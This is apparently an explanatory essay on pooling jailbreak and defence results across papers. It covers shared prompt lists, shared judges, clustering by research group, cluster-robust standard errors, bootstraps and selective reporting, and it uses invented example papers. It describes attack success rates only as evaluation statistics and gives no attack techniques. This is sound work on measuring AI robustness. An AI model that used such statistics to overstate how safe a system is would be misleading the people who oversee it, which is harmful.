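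A three-level model also misses error shared across groups. In the earlier example of five groups with four papers each, the pooled standard error was 4.9 points. If all 20 papers used the same list, and the list accounted for 15 of the 25 units of sampling variance, the variance of the mean would be 100/5 + 60/20 + 15, or 38. The standard error would be 6.2 points, but the model would estimate it at about 4.8.

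### Is a correlation of 0.6 realistic?

In the earlier example, two papers ran the same attack on the same model, and r was one third because the prompts' chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1. With one response per prompt, r would be 0.6 if half the prompts succeeded 89% of the time and the other half 11% of the time. If every prompt had the same chance of success, r would be zero, and sharing the prompt list would do no harm.

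Evidence from tests of general ability suggests that the correlation can be substantial even when the models differ. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that, for most tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a question was about the same as the variance of one model's score. If both scores have variance v and their correlation is r, the variance of the difference is 2v(1 − r), so this finding implies an r of about 0.5. The tests included coding and mathematics, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for jailbreaks. The correlation could be lower between papers that use different attacks, since a prompt that suits one attack may not suit another.

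Partial overlap reduces the correlation. If two papers use n₁ and n₂ prompts and have n₀ in common, the correlation between their results is roughly

r × n₀/√(n₁n₂),

provided the shared prompts are typical of both lists. With r at 0.6, a paper that uses all 520 AdvBench prompts and one that uses the 50-prompt subset have a correlation of 0.19.

The best remedy is to use more prompt lists. If the 16 papers used four separate lists of 100 prompts, with four papers on each, the pooled standard error would be 2.1 points instead of 3.95. Longer lists also help. With the same mix of easy and hard prompts, the lowest possible standard error is 5.5 points for a list of 50, 3.9 for 100, and 1.7 for 520. The last figure is too low for AdvBench, which contains duplicates.

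Rewriting the same requests reduces the standard error much less than adding new ones. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applied six attacks to each of the 520 AdvBench requests, which made 3,120 test samples. With an attack success rate of 50%, 3,120 independent samples would give a standard error of 0.9 points. If the six versions of a request have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error is 1.8 points.

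### This benchmark or harmful requests in general?

Whether shared prompts matter depends on what the pooled figure is for. A developer might want to know how often an attack succeeds on a particular list of 100 prompts, perhaps because a customer will test the model with that list. Wang distinguishes data noise, which is error from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which is error from variation in a model's answers to a given question. Only prediction noise matters to this developer, because the prompts are fixed.

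If the papers in the 16-paper example ran the same attack on the same model, data noise accounts for 15 of each paper's 25 units of variance and prediction noise for the other 10. The standard error is √(10/16), or 0.8 points, for the list of requests they share, and 3.95 points for harmful requests in general. The ordinary formula gives 1.25 points, which is too large for the list and much too small for harmful requests in general.

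Most readers of a jailbreak paper care about harmful requests in general, since real attackers don't restrict themselves to a public list. Even 3.95 points is optimistic for them, because it holds only if the list is a random sample of harmful requests. Huang and colleagues sorted harmful requests into 20 topics and found that AdvBench covers six of them and HarmBench 14. AdvBench has no requests about drugs or dangerous items, for example. If a model is easier to attack on the missing topics, every paper that uses AdvBench will understate the ASR, and no formula based on the papers' results can correct for that.

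Shared prompts matter less when the analyst pools robustness gains, because subtracting the defended rate from the undefended one removes much of the error that the prompts cause in both. On one mathematics test, Wang found that the standard error from data noise in the difference between two models was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so data noise made up less than a fifth of the variance. If the same held for the twelve invented papers on a defence, and they all used one list of prompts, the standard error of the mean reduction would rise from 3.9 points to at most 4.5. Clustering by research group would then be the larger problem, because differences between groups account for most of the variance.

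### Many teams, one data set

In a many-analysts study, an organiser gives the same data to several teams and lets each choose its own analysis. Bartoš and colleagues explain why ordinary meta-analysis fails in this setting. If every team ran the same analysis, all would report the same estimate, and the ordinary standard error would shrink towards zero as more teams joined, even though nobody had collected new data.

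If K teams have the same standard error, SE, the pooled standard error should instead be

√(SE² + τ²/K).

Here τ² is the variance caused by the teams' choices of analysis. It is divided by K because adding teams improves the estimate of the average over those choices. SE² isn't divided by K, because adding teams can't reduce the sampling error in the data.

The proposed method, single-dataset meta-analysis, takes two steps:

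1. Estimate τ² with an ordinary random-effects model.
2. Keep that τ², multiply each team's sampling variance by K, and pool the results again.

Each result then has a variance of K × SE² + τ², and the average of K such results has the variance given by the formula. The method estimates the average effect across reasonable analyses of the data and how much those analyses disagree. It needs only the published estimates and standard errors.

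Bartoš and colleagues applied the new method to three published projects. In one, 29 teams used the same football records to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. An ordinary meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.27, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.35. The new method gives 1.24, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.39. The interval is nearly twice as wide, but the evidence of bias is still strong.

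The conclusion changed in the other two projects. One covered 1,667 analyses of technology use and well-being among British adolescents, all with control variables. An ordinary Bayesian meta-analysis gives an interval of −0.011 to −0.009 for the standardised association, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a tiny harmful effect. The new method gives an interval of −0.03 to 0.01, so the data are compatible with no association.

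The last project asked whether unmarried people have a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Analyses with different sets of control variables estimated relative risks of 1.10 to 1.16. An ordinary Bayesian analysis finds the data about 120,000 times more likely if there is an association than if there isn't. With the new method, the data are seven times more likely if there is no association. The ordinary method gave its strongest result here because the estimates agreed so closely, but they agreed because the analyses used the same people.

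Results that share a benchmark are less dependent than results that share a dataset. The analysts in these projects worked from the same recorded outcomes, so the method treats their sampling errors as perfectly correlated. Two groups that test jailbreaks with the same prompts usually generate their own responses, and often use different models or attacks. Applying the method to the 16 papers would amount to setting r to 1, and would give a standard error of 5 points, the same as for a single paper, when the correct figure is 3.95.

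This makes the method useful as a worst case. If a conclusion holds with r set to 1, the analyst doesn't need to know the true correlation between papers that share a list. But the method requires that all the estimates be of the same quantity, so it wouldn't work for sixteen papers on sixteen different attacks, whatever prompts they used.

The analogy is closest when researchers score the same saved responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* applied eight judges to one fixed set of outputs for the AdvBench prompts. Hong and colleagues released 166,200 responses to harmful prompts. Other teams can now score these in their own ways, but their papers will all analyze one data set. Assuming perfect correlation is also nearly right if two papers send the same fixed jailbreak text to the same model at temperature zero, since the model will give much the same answers both times.

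### When every paper tests the same model

The formula for the floor applies to target models as well as prompts. Hong and colleagues tested 11 models, whose average ASR across 16 attacks ranged from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 49.2% for DeepSeek-V3, with a standard deviation of 16 points between models. If a hundred papers all test the same one of these models, their pooled ASR could easily be 16 points from the average for all such models. This gap is about four times the lowest standard error for a shared list of 100 prompts.

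The papers' results won't reveal this either, because the model's particular weakness affects all of them. A pooled ASR from papers on one model is best reported as a result for that model. Someone who wants to know about models in general needs papers on other models, because more papers on the same small Llama model add little.

### A shared judge

The standard error doesn't cover a judge's error at all, unlike the error due to a list of prompts. Suppose all 16 papers use a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures. A measured ASR of 50% then corresponds to a true rate of 33%. The correct interval for shared prompts, 42% to 58%, doesn't contain the true rate, and adding papers wouldn't help.

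When papers use different judges, part of this bias becomes visible as disagreement between their results. In the earlier example, judges' leniency varied with a standard deviation of 8 points. With four unrelated judges, each used in four papers, the standard deviation of the average error falls from 8 points to 4, and the differences between the judges show up in τ². But if all the judges are too lenient, the pooled ASR will still be too high.

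Research on other kinds of text suggests that the choice of scoring model can greatly affect the scores. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from several providers score the same texts. On average, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in scores. The rest came from some models scoring higher than others overall, and from models disagreeing about particular texts. If every study had used one provider's model, no one could have detected the overall difference between models.

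Papers that use the same judge may not share the same bias, because the judge's settings also affect its labels. Hong and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier labelled 83% to 94% of one attack's saved responses as harmful when given the disguised prompt, but only 3% to 18% when given the original request.

The direct way to correct a shared bias is to have people label some of the responses. In the example, the judge's bias is 17 points. If people labelled 400 responses chosen at random from the 16 papers, the analyst could estimate that bias with a standard error of about 2.3 points, assuming the labels are correct. The analyst could use this one estimate to correct the pooled figure for all 16 papers, but any error in it would then affect them all.

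Different groups rarely use the same prompts, models and judges. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), jailbreak studies commonly validate their judges separately, often on different data. Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute for labels. In tests for *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a GPT-4 judge agreed with human labels 81% to 85% of the time. At 81% accuracy, the measured attack success rate could be up to 19 percentage points too high or too low, or exactly right if false successes and missed successes cancel out.

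## Which methods allow for clustering, and when do they fail?

Correcting the standard error cannot remove a bias that every paper shares, such as one from using the same judge. Correlation within research groups is easier to handle. The methods for doing so differ mainly in how much they assume about the correlation, and the twelve invented papers on one defence show how much their results can differ.

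The simplest method replaces each group's papers with their average, then treats the averages as independent results. The twelve papers become seven numbers: 43 for the group with six papers, and 5, 15, 20, 25, 25 and 30 for the others. Their mean is 23.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, calculated from their scatter, and a 95% interval from 12.3 to 34.3. The method requires the groups to be independent of one another, and the interval also assumes that their averages are roughly normal and about equally variable. The analyst doesn't need to know the within-group correlation, but a group with one small test gets the same weight as a group with six large ones.

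The three-level model estimates the within-group correlation and uses it to set the weights, which gives an estimate of 23.7 points with an interval of 12.4 to 35.0. But it assumes that every pair of equally precise papers from the same group is equally correlated. MacKinnon and colleagues call this kind of model "almost certainly too simple", because a shared influence usually affects some members of a cluster more than others. For example, a group's lenient judge might add 30 points to one attack's ASR and none to another's.

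### Cluster-robust variance

Cluster-robust variance does not require a model of the correlation within groups. Economists have used it for decades, and Hedges, Tipton and Johnson adapted it to meta-analysis in 2010. It assumes only that the analyst knows which papers belong together and that different groups are independent. For a weighted average with G groups, the estimated variance is

V = [G/(G − 1)] × Σ_g(Σ_i a_i e_i)².

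Here a_i is paper i's share of the weight and e_i is its residual, the paper's result minus the pooled mean. The inner sum covers the papers in one group, and the outer sum covers the groups.

For the plain average of the twelve papers, 31.5 points, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Add up the residuals in each group. The large group's six results are all above the mean, and their residuals total 69. The other groups have one residual each, from −26.5 to −1.5.
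2. Multiply each total by 1/12, the weight of one paper, and square it. The large group contributes 33.1 and the other six groups contribute 8.3 between them.
3. Multiply the sum, 41.4, by 7/6 to get 48.2. The square root is 6.9 points.

Adding the residuals before squaring them allows for the correlation. Independent results would tend to fall on both sides of the mean, so their residuals would partly cancel, but the large group's residuals reinforce one another. With 6 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from 14.5 to 48.5 points, compared with 22.8 to 40.2 if the papers are treated as independent.

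A single squared total is a very crude estimate of a group's variance. Fisher and Tipton explain that the method works because these estimates average out over many studies. There are only seven groups here, and one accounts for 80% of the total.

The estimate also tends to be too small when one group is large. The large group's papers average 23 points more than the others, but because the group has half the weight in the pooled mean, they average only 11.5 points more than that mean. The factor of 7/6 does little to correct this.

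The CR2 correction, which Bell and McCaffrey proposed in 2002, adjusts each group separately. For a plain average, it divides a group's squared contribution by 1 − h, where h is the group's share of the weight. That doubles the large group's squared contribution and multiplies each of the others by 12/11. The variance becomes 75.2 and the standard error 8.7.

CR2 is usually combined with a second correction that adjusts the degrees of freedom. This correction, the Satterthwaite approximation, sets them at 2/c², where c is the standard deviation of the variance estimate divided by its mean. A variance estimate that depends mainly on one group is very noisy, so it gets few degrees of freedom. The twelve papers have about 3 degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 2.4 to 3.2 and widens the interval to roughly 4 to 59 points.

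A third version, CR3, is a jackknife. The analyst leaves out each group in turn, records how far the mean moves, adds up the squared movements and multiplies by (G − 1)/G. The square root of the result is the standard error, 11.0.

Pustejovsky recommends simulations that test a method on artificial data resembling the data in a particular application. The last column shows the results of a similar check, done by calculation: roughly how often each method's interval would contain the true average. The calculation assumes that all the effects and errors are normal and that the variances from the three-level model are correct, which makes the true standard error of the plain average 6.3.

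| Method for the plain average (31.5) | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers independent | 3.9 | 11 | 22.8 to 40.2 | 71% |
| Cluster-robust, simple correction | 6.9 | 6 | 14.5 to 48.5 | 87% |
| CR2 with Satterthwaite | 8.7 | 3 | 4 to 59 | 95% |
| CR3 (jackknife) | 11.0 | 6 | 4.5 to 58.5 | 92% |

The simple correction falls short because its variance estimate would average only 19, when the true variance is 39. The estimate from the actual data is higher than 19 because the large group happens to lie unusually far from the others. CR2's estimate would average 27, which is also too low. Its larger multiplier compensates here, but may not in other cases. Fisher and Tipton report simulations in which the Satterthwaite approximation was valid only with more than 4 degrees of freedom, so the interval of 4 to 59 is best read as a warning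 that the plain average depends too heavily on one group.

Tipton (2015) developed small-sample corrections for meta-analysis in *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression*. According to Fisher and Tipton, the paper recommends always using them because it is hard to know in advance when they are needed.

### Leaving out one group at a time

Each step of the jackknife is worth reporting along with the total. Without the large group, the mean of the remaining six papers is 20.0 points, with a standard error of 3.7 and an interval of 10.6 to 29.4. Leaving out any other group gives a mean between 31.6 and 33.9, so the plain average depends on the large group and hardly at all on the rest.

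The interval of 10.6 to 29.4 is narrower than any of the cluster-robust intervals, but it estimates a different average, the one for settings like those of the six small groups. Dropping the large group would make sense only if the analyst had a reason unrelated to its results, such as a judge known to be faulty.

The same exercise gives a different result for the average over groups. Leaving out the large group lowers that average from 23.3 to 20.0, and leaving out the paper that found a cut of 5 points raises it to 26.3. Because each group counts equally in this average, the large group has about as much influence as a single paper with an unusual result.

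### Combining a model with robust errors

The three-level model gives sensible weights, but its standard error may be wrong. Cluster-robust variance estimation allows for any pattern of correlation within groups but doesn't determine the weights. Pustejovsky and Tipton combine the two. The analyst chooses a working model, meaning a reasonable guess at the structure of the dependence, and estimates the mean with the weights it implies. The analyst then calculates a cluster-robust standard error for that mean, in case the guess was wrong.

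With the three-level model as the working model, the pooled cut for the twelve papers is again 23.7 points. The CR2 standard error is 4.8, on about 6 degrees of freedom, and the interval runs from 12.1 to 35.4. That interval is almost the same as the model's own, so there is no sign that the model's standard error is badly wrong.

The same CR2 correction gave an interval of 4 to 59 for the plain average. The intervals differ because no group has more than 16% of the weight in the three-level estimate, so no single residual dominates its variance. Changing the weights helps far more than refining the correction if an analyst wants to know what a new group would find. But if the analyst wants the average over published papers, changing the weights would change the question, so they have to accept the wide interval.

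Pustejovsky and Tipton say that a wrong working model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. This is no longer true if groups with better results publish more papers, because the weights then determine which average the model estimates.

Many safety papers report several results, for example one defence tested against five attacks on the same prompts. One model for such data, the correlated-and-hierarchical effects model, allows true effects to differ both between and within papers and allows sampling errors within a paper to be correlated. Papers rarely report the correlation between sampling errors, so the analyst assumes a value, such as 0.6, and checks whether other values change the answer. The analyst can also add a level for the research group, and should then cluster the robust standard errors by group rather than by paper.

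The gain in precision can be large for moderators that vary within papers. Pustejovsky and Tipton reanalysed 1,198 results from 117 trials of brief alcohol interventions for young people. The new model reduced the standard errors for different types of outcome by 14% to 43% compared with the older method, but made less difference for moderators that mostly varied between trials. In their simulated meta-analyses of 30 or 60 studies, confidence intervals had close to 95% coverage or more even when the working model was quite wrong. They warn that they did not test data in which one or a few studies supply far more results than the others, as in the twelve-paper example.

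Robust standard errors also make results less sensitive to guesses about correlation. *Cluster-Robust Estimators for Bivariate Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression* (Welz, Viechtbauer and Pauly, 2022) tested whether both average effects were zero in five cancer trials that each reported two survival outcomes. Raising the assumed correlation between the outcomes from 0.5 to 0.8 changed the model-based p-value from 0.138 to 0.206, but changed the p-value from the robust estimator CR2 only from 0.054 to 0.055. That stable p-value may still be wrong, because CR2 rejected true hypotheses far too often in the paper's simulations with so few trials.

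Researchers disagree about how much modelling is worthwhile. MacKinnon and colleagues argue that specifying the correlations in detail requires much stronger assumptions, which defeats the purpose of cluster-robust methods. Pustejovsky, who helped develop these methods for meta-analysis, said in 2026 that they draw attention away from building models "that we would actually put stock in". He has a good point about jailbreak papers, because a robust standard error treats a shared judge and a shared research team alike, as unexplained correlation, while a model that includes the judge can also predict the results with a different judge.

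### The wild cluster bootstrap

All the intervals so far take their multiplier from a t distribution, which may be a poor guide when groups are few. The wild cluster bootstrap instead uses the data to work out how large a test statistic chance could produce. To test whether the true mean cut is 20 points, the analyst would do the following:

1. Subtract 20 from every result.
2. Toss a coin for each group, and on tails reverse the sign of all the group's differences. Because a group's papers change sign together, the artificial data keep their correlation.
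3. Calculate the mean of the new differences and divide it by its cluster-robust standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of these ratios that are at least as large, ignoring sign, as the one from the real data.

The 95% interval contains every value of the true mean that the test doesn't reject at the 5% level. For the plain average of the twelve papers, it runs from about 13 to 42 points. It is not symmetric around 31.5 because the effect of reversing the large group's sign depends on the value being tested.

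Flipping one coin for each of seven groups gives only 128 possible patterns, and half of these are mirror images of the other half, so the p-value can never be lower than 1/64, or 1.6%. The test of a zero mean gives exactly this value. With five groups the minimum is 1/16, or 6.3%, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a remedy by Webb, which replaces the coin flip with a random multiplier that can take six values. Seven groups then have about 280,000 possible patterns.

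Joshi, Pustejovsky and Beretvas (2022), in *Cluster wild bootstrapping to handle dependent effect sizes in meta-analysis*, tested the method in two simulation studies and recommend it for hypothesis tests in small meta-analyses. It kept the false positive rate adequate with few studies and detected real effects more often than the existing small-sample corrections, especially in tests of several coefficients at once.

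Their advice doesn't settle which interval to trust for the twelve papers. MacKinnon and colleagues also favour the bootstrap for routine use, but say that it performs worse as groups become fewer and less alike, and the twelve papers have both problems. The choice of method hardly matters when several give similar intervals, but intervals of 13 to 42 and 4 to 59 for the same average suggest that the data can't support a precise answer.

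### How often the methods go wrong

No number of groups guarantees that cluster-robust intervals are safe. MacKinnon and colleagues say that the simple correction can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. Reliability depends most on how unequal the clusters are. A sample with 25 large clusters and 15 tiny ones behaves much like one with 25 equal clusters, while a sample with 5 large and 15 tiny ones behaves as if it had only 5.

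Their most extreme example has half of all observations in one cluster, as in the twelve-paper data. In those simulations, tests at the 5% level with the simple correction rejected a true hypothesis more often as the number of small clusters rose, and the rate approached 50% with 201 clusters.

Suppose half of the papers come from one group, whose papers all have nearly the same error, and the other half come from 200 small groups. The small groups' errors average out, so the error in the pooled mean is half the large group's error. The large group's residual is also half its error, because the group has pulled the mean halfway towards its own result. Since the group has half the weight, the estimated standard error is only a quarter of the group's error. The mean's error is therefore always close to twice its estimated standard error. That is almost exactly the threshold for a 5% test, so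 small chance differences decide whether the test rejects.

One cluster can hold much of the data. Studies of state corporate law that cluster by state have about half their data in one cluster, because roughly half of all US incorporations are in Delaware. The same pattern would appear when pooling studies of a jailbreak defence that only its inventors have studied in depth.

Having few studies is a problem even when they are similar in size. Welz and colleagues simulated meta-analyses in which most studies reported two correlated outcomes, and measured how often a 95% confidence region contained the true coefficients.

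| Studies | Simple correction | CR2 | Modified CR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25–50% | About 50% | Slightly above 95% |
| 10 | 65–75% | 70–80% | 93–94% |
| 20 | 80–86% | 82–87% | 93–94% |
| 40 | 87–91% | 88–91% | 92–94% |

An analyst should expect better figures than these for a single pooled mean. Each region covered four coefficients at once, which is very demanding with five studies, and the researchers did not use Satterthwaite degrees of freedom. Fisher and Tipton cite earlier simulations in which intervals had adequate coverage for an average with as few as 10 studies, but needed more than 40 for the slopes in a meta-regression. More than half of the meta-analyses in psychology and education have fewer than 40 studies.

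The modified CR3, one of two new estimators that Welz and colleagues propose, has better coverage but less power to detect effects. With ten studies and fairly large effects, the test based on it detected the effects about 70% of the time, compared with 87% for CR2. With five studies, it detected them only about 13% of the time. A safety researcher with results from five groups can use it to avoid false confidence but is unlikely to learn much about moderators.

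Another problem arises when a moderator takes one of its values in only one or two groups. Suppose only one of 20 groups used a keyword rule as its judge. The regression fits that group's average exactly, so the group's residuals add up to zero and contribute nothing to the estimated variance of the judge's effect. MacKinnon and colleagues say that the standard error in such cases can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. The wild cluster bootstrap tends to be too conservative instead and may almost never reject the null hypothesis. When only one group is on one side of the comparison, reporting its result separately is better than estimating a coefficient.

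### Choosing the level of clustering

Every cluster-robust method takes the clusters as given, so the analyst has to decide how wide to make them. If the clusters are too narrow, related papers fall into different clusters, and the formula omits the covariance between them. If they are too wide, the formula estimates covariances that are really zero, using fewer independent cluster totals.

The next table shows the results of applying the simple correction to the twelve papers when they are divided into groups in four different ways. The third division merges the large group with the papers that found cuts of 5 and 15 points, as the any-shared-author rule did in an earlier example.

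| Clusters | Number | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper | 12 | 3.9 | 22.8 to 40.2 |
| Research group | 7 | 6.9 | 14.5 to 48.5 |
| Large group joined to two low papers | 5 | 2.8 | 23.8 to 39.2 |
| Large group and everyone else | 2 | 11.5 | −115 to 178 |

With two clusters, there is only 1 degree of freedom, so the interval is useless. The third row is more dangerous because it looks precise. The large group's residuals total 69 and the two low papers' total −43, so adding them together cancels most of the evidence of clustering. The standard error is then smaller than if the analyst had ignored clustering.

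Economists often cluster at the widest feasible level. MacKinnon and colleagues call this attractive when there are many wide clusters but dangerous when there are few. A more conservative rule is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error. That rule would avoid the third row but pick the fourth, so the analyst should first exclude divisions with only a handful of clusters.

Formal tests can compare a narrow clustering with a wide one, but a dozen papers would rarely give such a test enough power to detect the wider correlation. If the test misses it, an analyst who relies on the result will use standard errors that are too small. It is safer to choose the groups based on what is known about how the papers were produced.

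### Clustering by group and by benchmark

Two-way clustering allows for correlation through both authors and prompts. It calculates the cluster-robust variance with the research groups as clusters, does the same with the prompt lists as clusters, and adds the two. Papers that share both a group and a list would count twice, so it then subtracts the variance calculated with each combination of group and list as a cluster:

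V = V_group + V_list − V_both.

Suppose five groups each publish one paper on each of four prompt lists, making 20 papers. Each result has a variance of 100 from the group, 15 from the list and 60 from everything else. Without estimation error, V_group would be 23.75, V_list 11.75 and V_both 8.75. The two-way variance would then be 23.75 + 11.75 − 8.75 = 26.75, for a standard error of 5.2 points. Clustering only by group would give a standard error of 4.9, and clustering only by list 3.4.

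The method assumes that two papers are independent if they share neither a group nor a list. Clustering instead by each combination of group and list requires a much stronger assumption, that two papers are independent unless they share both. Here it would treat all 20 papers as independent and give a standard error of 3.0.

Two-way clustering subtracts a term, so the estimated variance can come out negative. MacKinnon and colleagues say one solution is to leave out that term, which would give a standard error of 6.0 in the example. They also note that the theory behind two-way methods is still developing. The method needs many groups and many lists, and five groups and four lists are very few.

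Crossed random effects are usually more practical for a small literature. The model adds a term for the list to the three-level model:

y = μ + g + b + u + e

Here g is the effect of the research group, b is the effect of the prompt list, u is the paper's own effect, and e is its remaining sampling error. An analyst can add similar terms for the target model and the judge. The model treats the effects as additive, so it cannot capture a judge's leniency towards only one group's attack.

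The model can separate the group effect g from the list effect b only if some groups used more than one list and some lists were shared between groups. If each group uses only its own list, the model can estimate only the combined variance of the two effects. The standard error of the mean may still be right, because the two effects always occur together.

Neither method works if every paper uses the same list. In two-way clustering, all the residuals around the mean belong to one cluster and sum to zero, so V_list is zero. In the crossed model, the list's effect cannot be separated from μ. The analyst then has to supply the correlation from outside the meta-analysis, for example from prompt-level results, and report how the interval changes across plausible correlations.

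### A procedure for pooling safety results

The methods above leave the analyst many choices, and Pustejovsky and Tipton warn that trying several models until one gives the desired result is a form of p-hacking. They recommend choosing the working model based on how the data arose, ideally in a plan published before the analysis. For jailbreak or robustness papers, such a plan could have six steps.

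1. State the target. Say whether the pooled number should describe the average published paper, the average group or the result a new group should expect, and whether it concerns one list of prompts or harmful requests in general. Choose the effect size here too.
2. Record the sources of dependence. For every result, note the paper, the research group under at least two rules, the prompts, the target model, the judge, the number of attempts and any baseline number copied from another paper. Then count how many results each group and each list supplies.
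3. Choose the main working model and the clusters for the robust standard errors. With several results per paper, the model needs a level for the paper as well as one for the group.
4. Fit the model with two or more clusterings, such as author communities and senior authors. Add crossed effects if several groups share several lists. Use CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, and check the result with a wild cluster bootstrap if there are few groups.
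5. Leave out each group in turn, then each prompt list and each judge.
6. Report all the estimates, including those from clusterings that made the result less impressive. Give the number of groups, the largest group's share of the weight, the degrees of freedom, every variance with its interval, and the prediction interval for a new group.

For the twelve papers, a developer would report a pooled cut of 23.7 points as the main result, with a 95% interval of 12.1 to 35.4 and a prediction interval for a new group of −7.6 to 55.1. The developer would also report that one group wrote half of the papers, and that the mean is 20.0 without that group and 31.5 if every paper has the same weight.

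Robust standard errors protect only the confidence interval for the mean. The prediction interval depends on the estimated variances, and in the alcohol trials those estimates changed substantially with the assumed correlation between results from the same trial, particularly when it was above 0.8. An analyst should recalculate the prediction interval under each working model, even when the mean and its standard error barely change.

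## Does selective reporting distort the pooled result?

The pooled cut of 23.7 points is based on the assumption that the twelve invented papers are a fair sample of the tests researchers ran. If other teams tried the defence, saw no benefit and never wrote it up, the true average cut is smaller, and correcting for clustering will not reveal that.

Selective reporting occurs when a result is more likely to reach readers because of what it shows. It includes publication bias, where whole studies go unpublished, and p-hacking, where researchers adjust their data or methods until a result becomes statistically significant. Irsova, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2023) say in *Meta-Analysis of Social Science Research*, a guide for economists, that a meta-analyst usually can't tell the two apart, and that they can easily double the typical reported effect.

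### Funnel plots and the regressions based on them

A funnel plot shows each study's effect size against its precision, usually 1/SE. Precise studies lie close together at the top and imprecise ones spread out below, so without selection the points form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the lower corners is empty.

Selective reporting affects small studies most because they need a larger effect to reach statistical significance. The table assumes that every test of a defence has the same true effect, and that a paper appears only if its cut in ASR is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.

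| Prompts per paper (approximate) | Standard error (points) | Average published cut if the true cut is 0 | Average published cut if the true cut is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| 25 | 10 | 23.4 | 24.9 |

In the third column, the average published cut is always 2.34 standard errors, so the results lie on a straight line that reaches zero when the standard error does. Economists look for such a line with the regression

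y_i = β₀ + β₁SE_i + e_i,

weighting each study by 1/SE_i². The funnel-asymmetry test (FAT) checks whether the slope, β₁, is zero. The precision-effect test (PET) checks whether the intercept, β₀, is zero. The intercept is the predicted result of a study with no sampling error, which would have no need of a lucky draw. By a convention that Haghnejad and Farahati describe, selection is "substantial" if the slope is significant and between 1 and 2 in size, and "severe" if it is significant and above 2.

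The last column is curved, because nearly all the large studies are significant anyway and selection hardly affects them. A straight line through its four averages has an intercept of 8.1, which is too low. The precision-effect estimate with standard error (PEESE) uses the squared standard error instead:

y_i = γ₀ + γ₁SE_i² + e_i

This gives an intercept of 9.7, close to the true 10. But for the third column, where the true effect is zero, PEESE gives 3.0 while PET gives zero. Economists therefore run PET first and switch to PEESE only if PET finds an effect.

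*Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026) shows how much the choice of correction can matter. The published estimates of short-run price elasticity averaged −0.27. The corrected average was −0.16 with PET and −0.23 with PEESE.

Both regressions assume that, without selection, effects would be unrelated to standard errors. That assumption can fail even when there is no selection. *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* gives the example of small studies that use a more intense treatment and so have larger true effects. The regressions also need studies with different standard errors. All twelve invented papers have a standard error of 5 points, so they would lie in a horizontal row on the funnel plot, and neither regression could be fitted to them.

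### Selection models

A selection model describes the missing results directly. In the version that Pustejovsky (2025), in *Investigating selective reporting in meta-analyses of dependent effect sizes*, sets out, results before selection follow the usual random-effects model, with mean μ and variance τ² + SE_i². The relative chance that a result is available is then

1 if its one-sided p-value is below 0.025, and λ otherwise.

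If λ is 1, there is no selection. If λ is 0.2 and the analyst finds four non-significant results, the model implies that about 20 existed. The model estimates λ from the shape of the data, because selection leaves fewer results below the significance threshold than a normal distribution would have.

For the twelve papers, the threshold is a cut of 9.8 points. A normal distribution with the mean and variance from the ordinary analysis would put 6% of results below it. That is 0.7 of the twelve papers, and one was observed. This comparison shows no sign of selection, but one paper is too few to rule it out. A cruder check is to ask how many missing results would matter. If two more groups had found no benefit and not reported it, including them would lower the average over groups from 23.3 to 18.1 points, below the 20 that the developer in the earlier example needed.

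Correcting for selection also reduces precision. Pustejovsky gives the example of research on whether seeing the colour red makes people rate others as more attractive. The ordinary average was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.06. The selection model lowered the average to 0.13 but raised its standard error to 0.14. It estimated λ at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.62, which is compatible with almost any amount of selection. Simply comparing the preregistered studies with the rest was more informative. The 11 preregistered studies averaged −0.05, and the others averaged 0.25.

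According to Irsova, Doucouliagos and colleagues, funnel methods assume that selection depends on the size of the estimate, and they can handle some p-hacking. Selection models assume that selection depends on the p-value and that each reported result is unbiased, which rules out p-hacking.

A selection model that assumes the wrong form of selection can make bias worse. In one simulation in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026), the chance of publication rose gradually with a study's statistical power instead of jumping at the significance threshold, and the true effects weren't normally distributed. The model fitted the non-normal shape as selection in the opposite direction, which raised an already inflated estimate from 0.13 to 0.17. Jailbreak papers seldom report p-values. The threshold that matters to their authors may well be whether a method beats the best earlier one, in which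 case a step at p = 0.025 would be in the wrong place.

### Spurious precision

All these methods assume that the reported standard errors are accurate. *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* (Irsova, Bom and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers' choices make the standard errors too small.

Suppose an economist's estimate is 4 with a standard error of 5. To make it significant, the economist could search for a method that gives an estimate of 9.8. The standard error would still be large, so weighting by precision would limit the damage. The economist could instead keep the estimate of 4 and find a way of calculating the standard error that gives 2.04, perhaps by clustering the data differently. The estimate is then unbiased, but its weight in a common-effect meta-analysis is six times what it should be. If many researchers do this whenever their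 estimates are small, the plain average of their results is still right, but the weighted average is too low. PET and PEESE do even worse, because they extrapolate towards the studies that seem most precise.

In practice, one decision often changes both the estimate and its standard error. The main simulations had 80 studies and a true effect of 1, and half of the researchers were willing to p-hack. If their result wasn't positive and significant, they replaced a control variable with less relevant ones until it was, which raised the estimate and shrank its standard error. As the scope for this grew, the standard methods became more biased, eventually more so than the plain average they were meant to improve on. Even selection models sometimes did worse than the plain average when shrinking standard errors accounted for only about a quarter of the selection.

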